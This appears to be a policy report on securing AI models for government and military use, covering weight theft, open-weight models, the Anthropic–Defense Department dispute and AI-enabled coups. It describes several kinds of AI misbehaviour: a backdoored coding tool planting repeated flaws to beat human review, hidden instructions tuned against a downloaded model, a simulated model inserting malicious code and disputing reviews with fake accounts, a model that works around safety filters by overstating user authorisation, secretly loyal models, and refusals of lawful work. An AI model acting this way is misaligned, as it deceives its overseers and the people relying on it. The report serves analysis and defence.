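|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
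| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable agencies |

To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. They listed ways to steal weights, looked for evidence that attackers had used each one, and asked the experts which kinds of attacker could carry it out. The levels cover only theft and copying, so a developer could reach level 5 and still release a model trained on poisoned data.

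Weights are easier to protect than some other secrets, such as a model's design, which an engineer can carry in his head. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice. Most staff also don't need to read the weights directly, so from level 3 RAND recommends interfaces that let people use a model without being able to copy it.

Public use makes a model harder to protect, because it has to stay online for customers. A copy on a classified network can be much more isolated. But if the developer serves the same weights to the public from a less secure data centre, a foreign intelligence service can steal them there, so bringing the classified copy up to level 5 does little to prevent theft.

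Today's developers are difficult to place on this scale. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for Astra and encrypted its checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Anthropic lists security controls against weight theft among its protections for Mythos 5.1. Neither description includes a RAND level, and a list of measures is not enough to determine one, because the level depends on which attackers could still get through. Encryption, for instance, does little against an insider who can use the key. RAND judged in 2024 that sufficient security would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be".

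### Open-weight models on closed networks

Once anyone can download a model's weights, theft matters only for a copy that a department has trained further on secret documents, because a thief might be able to extract some of the documents' contents.

Open-weight models give a government more control. It can keep one version for as long as it likes, train it on its own documents and remove refusals that get in the way, without asking the developer. The supplier cannot withdraw the model or change it remotely. The War Department said its May 2026 agreements were partly meant to avoid dependence on a single vendor. Two of the eight companies, NVIDIA and Reflection, promote open-weight models, but the department did not specify which models they would supply.

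In return, the department loses the developer's monitoring, much as it would with a closed model on a disconnected network. It also needs its own filters, because most of the safeguards around a commercial service are separate from the weights.

An open-weight model also lets attackers test their attacks in private. A foreign intelligence service that learns which model a department uses can download it and try thousands of hidden instructions until one works. It can then put that instruction in a document likely to reach the department's analysts. These tests would be less reliable if the department had trained its copy of the model further. With a closed model, the service would have to run its tests through an account, where the developer might notice.

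The government may give up some capability too. UK AISI found in July 2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

The same gap limits what restricted access can achieve for the public. If the gap stays at four to seven months, open-weight models would match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5.1 between January and April 2027, and no developer could vet the people who download them. This projection assumes the gap for the two models tested also applies to the strongest closed model. Restricting access would still give defenders several months to fix the vulnerabilities the models can find.

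### Safeguards that resist retraining

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and its refusals rarely survive that training. Researchers have tried to make more durable safeguards, such as unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Unlearning has worked poorly against people who want the knowledge back. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), attackers can consistently undo existing methods for making open models resist tampering, often within a few hundred steps of further training.

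EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered text on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications, out of the pre-training data so that the models would not learn it. It then tried to reverse the effect by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens of biorisk papers that experts had labelled. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as earlier methods had withstood, and filtering had not reduced their general abilities.

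The result is encouraging, but 300 million tokens is not much for a well-funded attacker. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens, nearly 900 times as many. The test also measured stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, because researchers cannot safely test whether someone could make a weapon. And filtering controls only what the model has learned, so a user can still paste a paper into the prompt or connect the model to a document store.

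Filtering has worked less well for models that handle genetic sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that further training could rapidly restore the missing knowledge in some cases. Even without further training, simple probes could find useful signals about dangerous viruses inside the models.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* gives the example of Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes humans, animals and plants) out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it on sequences from 110 viruses that harm humans and partly restored its ability to work with such viruses. GovAI concludes that filtering training data slows or deters attackers but does not block them. In October 2026, UK AISI similarly found that filtering was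 effective and selective for open-weight protein models but would not necessarily last through further training.

The difference may depend on how much an attacker has to replace. The sequences of a hundred viruses make a small, well-organised public dataset, while practical knowledge of biology is scattered across a vast number of papers and takes a language model longer to learn. Nobody has shown this, and the longer learning time would not protect a language model from an attacker willing to keep training.

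A safeguard that resists retraining can be a disadvantage for a government. A laboratory that develops defences against biological attack might want the knowledge that the developer filtered out, and more durable filtering would make that knowledge harder to restore. Anthropic can serve both public and government users with one set of weights because its filters sit outside the model. The developer of an open-weight model would have to train two versions, release the filtered one and protect the other from theft, which gives up much of the convenience of an open model.

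### A public coding tool in a contractor's office

Suppose an engineer at a defence contractor uses a public coding tool to write part of the control software for a military radio. The engineer reviews the code, the contractor compiles and signs the program, and the department installs it on a classified network. If someone had backdoored the tool's model to add a subtle flaw to code of this kind, the flaw would now be on the network, even though no AI model runs there.

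Most of the department's protections would miss the flaw. The signature would match, because the contractor signed the flawed program. A scan for backdoored models would not help, because there would be no model to scan. The tool runs on ordinary office computers for thousands of other customers, so it would probably not count as a national security system, although the radio would.

Human review helps, but an attacker can beat it by repetition. Suppose reviewers catch 90 per cent of planted flaws and each catch is independent. If the tool plants one flaw, it has a 10 per cent chance of getting through. If it plants ten, the chance that at least one gets through is

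1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 per cent

With twenty planted flaws, the chance that at least one gets past the reviewers is 88 per cent. The reviewers would almost certainly catch some of the flaws, but each would look like an ordinary programming mistake, so the attacker would risk little by planting more. If the contractor used the same compromised model to check the code, the model might pass every planted flaw. A model from a different developer would be a better check.

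The nearest evidence on this route is UK AISI's simulation, in which Astra put malicious code into open-source projects and used fake accounts to dispute accurate reviews. Contractors also use open-source software, so a similar attack could reach the radio even if the contractor's engineers never used AI. The simulation did not involve a tampered coding tool, and Astra had its filters off, but it shows that a current model can do some of the work of getting malicious code past reviewers.

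An intact tool can also exceed its instructions. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. At that rate, a contractor generating a million outputs a year could still see up to 100 cases.

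A special edition for contractors would have the same backdoor as the public one if it had the same weights. The records that the department now requires of its software teams would help investigators trace the affected programs, but only after somebody had discovered the backdoor. To prevent such a backdoor, the department would need evidence about how the developer trained a product sold to everyone.

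Developers can't yet provide strong evidence of that kind. For now, it is more realistic for contractors to treat AI-written code as the work of an unknown programmer and test it before it goes into a military system. Thorough testing is expensive, so they would have to reserve most of it for code whose failure could kill people or expose secrets.

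## Whether a developer's limits are safeguards or defects

In March 2026 the Defense Department barred its contractors from using Anthropic's models on department work. It objected to limits that Anthropic had openly set on military use of Claude, and did not claim to have found a backdoor or poisoned training data. Anthropic challenged the department in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

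The same refusal can be useful or harmful depending on who is asking. If a model on a public service refuses to explain how to disable a radar, it may stop a saboteur. On a military network, the person asking may be planning a lawful air raid, in which case the refusal is a fault in a system the mission depends on. Similarly, an automatic cut-out that stops a factory press whenever a sensor trips protects the operator, but the same cut-out on an aircraft engine could kill everyone on board.

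### Three kinds of limit

A developer can restrict a government's use of a model by contract, by training, or by keeping some control of the model after delivery.

A contract term binds the customer but does not change the model. It is normally part of the usage policy, the developer's contractual rules on what customers may do. If an officer breaks the rule, the model still carries out the task. The developer can complain, sue or stop supplying new versions only if it finds out about the breach.

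Trained behaviour is in the model's weights, so a model that has learned to refuse a task may refuse it in the middle of an operation, even if the contract allows the task. Training is also imprecise, so the model may refuse tasks that nobody meant to forbid.

A developer that runs the servers or installs the updates may be able to alter the model or switch it off after delivery. The model might then fail even if an earlier version had passed the department's tests.

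| Limit | What happens when an officer requests a forbidden task | Whether testing would reveal the limit | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The model does the task and the department is in breach | No, but the department can read the contract | The two parties, by agreement |
| Trained behaviour | The model may refuse | Yes, if testers request that task | The developer, or anyone else who can retrain the weights |
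| Power to alter or switch off | It depends on what the developer has done since delivery | No, because the change comes later | Whoever controls the servers and updates |

### How Anthropic adapts Claude for governments

Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic built for US national security customers working in classified environments. Anthropic says the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and went through the same safety testing as its other models. The company gave no figure for the drop in refusals.

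The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's favour, describes the arrangement in more detail. The commercial version of Claude has trained behaviour, safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Monitoring on Claude Gov is much weaker. It gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

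Anthropic's military usage policy was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy a purely contractual limit, because Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the department used the model.

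Anthropic's public rules for governments look stricter than the terms it gave the military. Its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows selected agencies to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis but keeps the bans on domestic surveillance, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons. The exceptions apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier of the company's risk scale. Anthropic presumably negotiated the military terms separately.

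Anthropic decides which agencies qualify by considering whether the model suits the task, what the law lets the agency do, and what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes. It also considers whether the agency is willing to keep talking to the company and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has. An official could reasonably dislike the oversight criterion, because it means a supplier assesses whether a government agency is accountable enough to be its customer.

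### From the lawful-use directive to the designations

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a lawful-use term, a clause that lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March.

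On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general. He ordered the department to include the lawful-use term in any contract for AI services.

A military operation that month made relations worse. Media reports that Anthropic put into the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). An Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in the operation. Michael took this as the company questioning a use that its contract plainly allowed. The California court found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Before the department acted against the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection.

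The final break took little more than a week:

- **24 February:** Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the lawful-use term. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or else use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.
- **26 February:** Amodei publicly refused.
- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
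- **3 March:** Hegseth signed formal designations under two different statutes. Anthropic received notice the next day.
- **4 March:** Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."
- **5 March:** The department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### The department's case

Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He warned that Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that it might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He also objected to terms of service stricter than the law, and to what he described as Anthropic's increasingly hostile manner towards the department in the press.

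He also complained that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. Michael later said that at a December meeting, the company's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If that is what they meant, the objection is strong, because a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

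The department's supporters also argue on democratic grounds. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeals case. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that it should not become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, and Congress can change surveillance law, but neither gets a vote on a supplier's terms of service.

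This is a good reason for the department to buy from another company, which Anthropic never disputed it could do. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic might sabotage a model it had already delivered.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. The limit on weapons rests mainly on a claim about the product. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote the company's view that frontier models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons". This is similar to a crane manufacturer stating a maximum load. The department could in principle rebut Anthropic's claim by testing the model and showing that it is reliable enough.

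The limit on surveillance is partly about the product too, since Anthropic feared Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the company also argued that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights and that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Testing the model could not settle that disagreement, because it is about what the government should be allowed to do.

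Anthropic denied wanting a say in operations. Amodei wrote in his public refusal that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026) quotes the company's opening brief to the appeals court, in which Anthropic wrote that Hegseth "did not discover malicious code, hidden access, or covert ties to a foreign adversary".

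The weak point in Anthropic's position is enforcement. If the limits exist only in a contract and the company cannot see how the department uses Claude, they protect Americans only as long as the department keeps its word. They may still have some effect, because government lawyers read contracts and a breach could become public. But the less Anthropic can enforce its limits, the less they can restrain an official who means to break the law.

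### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. Both statutes let the department exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
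| Last verb in the list of threats | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Whether bad intent is necessary | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The department retaliated against Anthropic's speech | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
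| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin read the 2010 law in light of its purpose. Congress was worried about attacks through a global technology industry, and the department's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She held that Anthropic did not meet the definition.

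The department's memo had assumed that Anthropic could access Claude after deployment, but the department had to back away from that assumption. The California court treated it as undisputed that a deployed model is static and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which cloud providers and the department test before use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

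Lin thought the department had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. It had granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with both limits in place. Michael was still negotiating the day after Hegseth signed the designations, and the government later discussed using the company's Mythos model for sensitive work. She also noted that Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Anthropic as essential. A supplier can be both essential and unreliable, but a department that expected sabotage would be unlikely to want to force the company it suspected to keep supplying it.

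In the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk exists if anyone might sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority's argument runs roughly as follows:

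1. To manipulate a product is to "arrange, operate, or control" it, according to the wording that The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* takes from Anthropic's later petition.
2. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so it manipulates how Claude functions. Katsas called this a "certainty", not just a risk.
3. The law is concerned with what a supplier does to a product, and the supplier's reasons do not matter. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions".
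4. The department could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The majority relied on Anthropic's training of the model, its theoretical ability to supply updates, and past cases in which Claude had refused government requests. It did not need to find that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had also abandoned this claim on appeal.

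The wording of the law gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the four verbs, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But if "manipulate" covers any deliberate arrangement of how a product works, Congress had little apparent reason to list sabotage separately. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

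Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent, she argued that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage. She did not think the law was meant for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

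Her objection is hard to answer, because every developer that trains its model to refuse anything is manipulating it in the majority's sense. The law also requires the Secretary to find that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority deferred to Hegseth on those points, so in practice the main limit on the law is the judgement of the official using it.

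At the hearing, Katsas and Rao had also worried about AI models in general. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions are fair, but they also apply to the models the department bought to replace Claude. Testing can miss a backdoor in any of these models, and a new version might behave in ways the department did not expect.

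### Whether the department punished speech

As the D.C. Circuit said, the rulings on the two statutes can both be right because the texts differ. The free speech rulings are much harder to reconcile because the courts considered largely the same events.

To win on this point, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government had taken serious action against it, and that the speech had caused the action. The majority accepted the first two but rejected the third because of the timing, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had still included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, but the department kept negotiating and acted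 only after he refused the lawful-use term.

This is good evidence that there would have been no designation without the refusal, but it doesn't show that the speech made no difference. The department could have responded to the refusal by ending its own contracts, but it went further and barred other companies from using Claude in their work for the department. Michael's memo lists Anthropic's dealings with the press among the things that had raised the risk. The California court gave this more weight, and concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company.

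Henderson did not reach the free speech claim because she thought the designation was unlawful on other grounds. Of the four judges, two found no retaliation, one found retaliation, and one did not decide.

### What the refusals show

The two courts also seem to disagree about whether Anthropic could enforce its limits, but their statements can both be true, because a developer can train limits into a model before delivery and have no control over it afterwards. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits, while Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

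But it matters whether Anthropic had done this, and the known refusals are poor evidence that it had. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the appeal record describes Claude refusing requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. None of these requests is obviously for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous warfare. The refusals look more like side effects of training a model for public use, where someone who pastes in a secret document or a plan for a killing is more likely to intend harm.

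Another example in the California case fits this explanation. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some prompts. Scientists who study dangerous diseases ask questions that safeguards designed for the general public are likely to block. The California court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic handled the problem.

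Measured refusal rates do not show how serious the problem was for the military. In one of the tests described earlier, a public version of Claude refused fewer military questions than its two rivals, but none of the tests covered Claude Gov, which outside researchers cannot normally use. It would help most to compare how often Claude Gov and its replacements refuse the same lawful tasks.

The department could measure the refusal rate itself. If it gives a model 3,000 lawful requests typical of a mission and the model refuses none, the highest plausible refusal rate is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 per cent, by the rule used earlier for failures in testing. At 2,000 similar requests a day, the department should expect at most about two refusals a day. That would be a nuisance for analysts summarising reports, but a system that fires interceptors at incoming missiles would need a far lower rate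 and much more testing.

Testers would also know what to test, because Anthropic stated its two limits openly. They could ask the model to track a missile, then to recommend an interceptor, then to launch it without human approval, and see which requests it refuses. A backdoor is harder to test for because the attacker keeps the trigger secret.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department around the time the department broke with Anthropic. OpenAI says it keeps control of its safety stack, the protective measures around the model.

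If that is accurate, OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had:

| | OpenAI, by its own account | Claude Gov, according to the California court |
|---|---|---|
| After deployment | OpenAI has discretion over the protective layer around the model | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model |
| Company staff | Cleared staff in the loop | Anthropic cannot see prompts |
| Safeguards outside the weights | A safety stack that OpenAI controls | Monitoring that cannot block anything |

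If OpenAI's safety stack blocked a lawful request during an operation, the commander would be no better off than if Claude had refused it. OpenAI would also be manipulating its product, as the D.C. Circuit uses the term. Yet in May the department chose OpenAI as one of eight companies for its classified networks, under agreements for "lawful operational use".

The department may believe that OpenAI's safeguards will not block lawful work, or it may care less about technical control than about which side the contract gives the final say. Some evidence supports the second explanation. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or vulnerable to compromise.

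In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". If he is right, OpenAI's safeguards restrict the military less than it suggests, which would also help explain why the department accepted them. Amodei's company, a rival, has an interest in making those safeguards sound weak, just as OpenAI has an interest in making them sound strong.

### The request for a rehearing

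On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also made arguments about the law's notice procedures, due process and retaliation.

A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

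The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. These cases show that the full court is willing to step in, but they don't show how often it has declined to do so.

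The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors on defence programmes to treat it as an active requirement regardless of the California ruling, and to look for indirect uses, such as a subcontractor's software that relies on Claude. The California court's permanent injunction also stands, and neither side had taken that case further by mid-October.

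### Which limits integrity covers

Integrity means that no one has tampered with the model by changing it secretly or without authorisation. A department may find a contract term unacceptable and refuse to sign, but the term does not change the model.

A refusal that the developer trained into the model before delivery and disclosed to the customer is not tampering. The developer had the authority to train its own model, and the customer could test the result and reject it. If Anthropic had promised a model that would control autonomous weapons and secretly trained it to miss, that would be tampering, even if its motives were good. The D.C. Circuit's majority therefore had good reason to think that good motives are no defence. But it did not apply the distinction between open and secret changes, which separates Anthropic's conduct from a saboteur's.

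Integrity covers a supplier's power to alter a model after delivery. Using that power without the customer's consent would be tampering, though merely having it is not. A department should therefore find out whether a supplier has this power and, if so, remove or control it. The White House's June memorandum takes this approach with its rule against modifying a system without the government's approval. The rule would have little effect on Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not alter once it was running, but it matters more for OpenAI's safety stack.

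Refusals that a developer trains openly still matter to a military user, but they are closer to a problem of availability than of integrity. A department can measure the refusal rate, ask for a version that refuses less, or buy from another company. It has good reason to reject a model that will not do a lawful task it needs, and it can do so without calling the supplier a saboteur.

A refusal can be a defect even if both sides accept the limit it came from. Suppose a developer discloses that its model will not attack targets without human approval, and the model then also refuses to help shoot down an incoming drone when an officer has approved the shot. The developer should fix this refusal, because the developer did not know about it and the customer never agreed to it.

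## Misuse by authorised government users

A contract term requiring lawful use leaves open who will stop officials who want to use a model unlawfully. On a classified network, the user has a security clearance, the model may not have been tampered with, and the developer may be unable to see the prompts.

### Rule-breaking, unlawful orders and disputed uses

Suppose an intelligence agency has a model that can search intercepted messages, travel records and location data bought from commercial brokers. Three of its staff use it:

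- An analyst looks up where his former wife is living.
- A deputy director orders files on the journalists who are investigating her, which the law forbids.
- A team maps who attended a protest outside a military base. The agency's lawyers have approved this, but civil liberties groups think it is wrong.

The analyst is breaking his employer's rules, while the deputy director is using her authority to break the law. The two sides disagree about whether the protest map is misuse.

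| Safeguard | The analyst | The deputy director | The protest map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Stop him if his job does not require those records | Weak, because she can grant access | No effect, because the team has access |
| Logs | Expose him if somebody reads them | Expose her only if somebody outside her command reads them | Show what the team did, but not whether it was right |
| Legal review | No effect, because he will not ask | Works if the lawyers do not answer to her | Already done |
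| Refusal by the model | May stop an obvious search, but he can lie about its purpose | May stop her if the model recognises the order as unlawful | Would overrule the agency's lawyers |

None of these safeguards can settle the argument over the protest map. Congress could settle it by changing the law, or a court could if someone with the right to sue found out about the map. The same gap exists for weapons. Democratic senator Warren (2026) points out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Defense Department from using lethal autonomous weapons, so a contract that allows all lawful uses also allows the use of those weapons.

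Another obstacle for the deputy director is that she currently needs staff to do the searching, and one of them might refuse, complain to the inspector general or call a reporter. If a model can do the work, she no longer needs the staff.

### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought applies this reasoning to a whole country. Nobody can seize power alone, because even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

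The next assumption is that AI will surpass the best human experts at skills useful for taking power, such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. One developer could run millions of copies. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that such AI was far beyond the systems of the time, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. AI systems have become a good deal better at hacking since then, as GPT-6.2 Astra's success against a simulated company network shows.

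Forethought expects governments and armed forces to give AI systems work that people now do, because their rivals will do the same, and a war or other emergency could rush the decision. A coup could succeed with an army that is only partly automated. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

If all this happens, a leader would no longer need many people's cooperation, and a small group that controls the AI could take over. Forethought describes three ways a small group could gain that control.

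One risk is open loyalty, where AI systems are openly trained to obey a particular leader. In one hypothetical example, a military buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots then carry out illegal orders. This could happen without a plot, since a commander-in-chief has a legitimate reason to want military systems to obey him.

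Another risk is that AI models could be secretly loyal to someone, most likely an executive at a leading AI company. The executive could have each generation of models pass this loyalty to the next until it reaches military systems.

The third is exclusive access. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a head start of a few months could become an enormous lead. An official with sole access to the best hacking system could use it to take over the army's robots. A company executive with a similar lead in weapons design might secretly build a private force, even if the military had automated nothing.

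Only secret loyalty involves tampering. If officials openly ordered a model that put the president's commands above the law, the installed file would match the developer's signed original and the training records would be accurate, so the model would pass integrity checks.

### What Forethought proposes

Forethought recommends that developers train models to follow the law, and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get around a company's security. It says contracts with governments should contain similar rules. It recommends enforcing these rules with audits, logs and security that works even against a company's own senior executives.

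For the military, Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Orders to a large group of weapons might need approval from several officials, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. It also proposes that the military should buy from several suppliers that do not all rely on the same developer's AI, and that each weapon should have a remote off-switch that works independently of the model. More tentatively, it suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

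Forethought hopes that contract terms will be hard to remove because a government cannot change them by itself. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is evidence against this. The department could not make the company drop its two limits, but it could turn to suppliers that accepted the lawful-use term. A contractual limit therefore lasts only as long as competing suppliers also insist on it.

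### Objections from law and command

One objection is that the law already forbids such misuse. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president. Congress can impeach officials, and it would have to fund a robot army for many years before anyone could misuse that army. This is a good reason to doubt that a coup of this kind could happen soon.

It is a weaker reply to the argument itself, because these laws depend on people to carry them out. A coup would be just as illegal with robots as with soldiers, but fewer people would be able to refuse to take part.

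Existing military command suggests a fairly simple remedy. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for ensuring its use is legal. If junior officers each controlled a small number of autonomous weapons, a general planning a coup would still need many officers to cooperate. Forethought also proposes this. Dividing control this way would slow operations, and speed is one of the main reasons to automate.

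Another objection is that the argument depends on several uncertain events. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but does not estimate it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four events has an even chance: AI becomes capable enough, armed forces deploy it widely, control of it becomes concentrated, and somebody then attempts a coup and succeeds. If these are independent, the chance of all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. They probably are not, since an arms race would make all of the first three more likely. But even a much smaller risk would justify simple precautions, such as requiring a second official to approve large operations.

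### The case for AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed proposal for replacing the lost human check. It argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break important laws, such as the core of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gives the order. It contrasts such agents with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for its boss.

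Their argument relies on the weakness of punishment after the fact. In one example, a prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. To punish him for being disrespectful, the warden forges a doctor's note so that the pharmacy withholds the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages.

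If an AI system ran the prison and injured the prisoner in the same way, the prisoner would have nobody to sue. The prisoner could not sue the system, because the statute allows suits only against a "person". The medical staff would not be liable, because the system had deceived them, and the state in the example is immune from such suits.

Congress or the state could close that gap by making governments liable for their AI systems. Liability would still deter AI less than it deters people, because an AI agent does not fear prison or a lawsuit. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few scholars at a Cambridge workshop disputed this point about government agents, though the group disagreed about how well liability would work for private companies.

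Basing refusals on law also partly answers the objection, raised against Anthropic's limits, that an unelected company should not have a veto. A model that refuses because a statute forbids the task is applying a rule that elected representatives passed. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law of agency, under which someone who acts for another must still obey the law.

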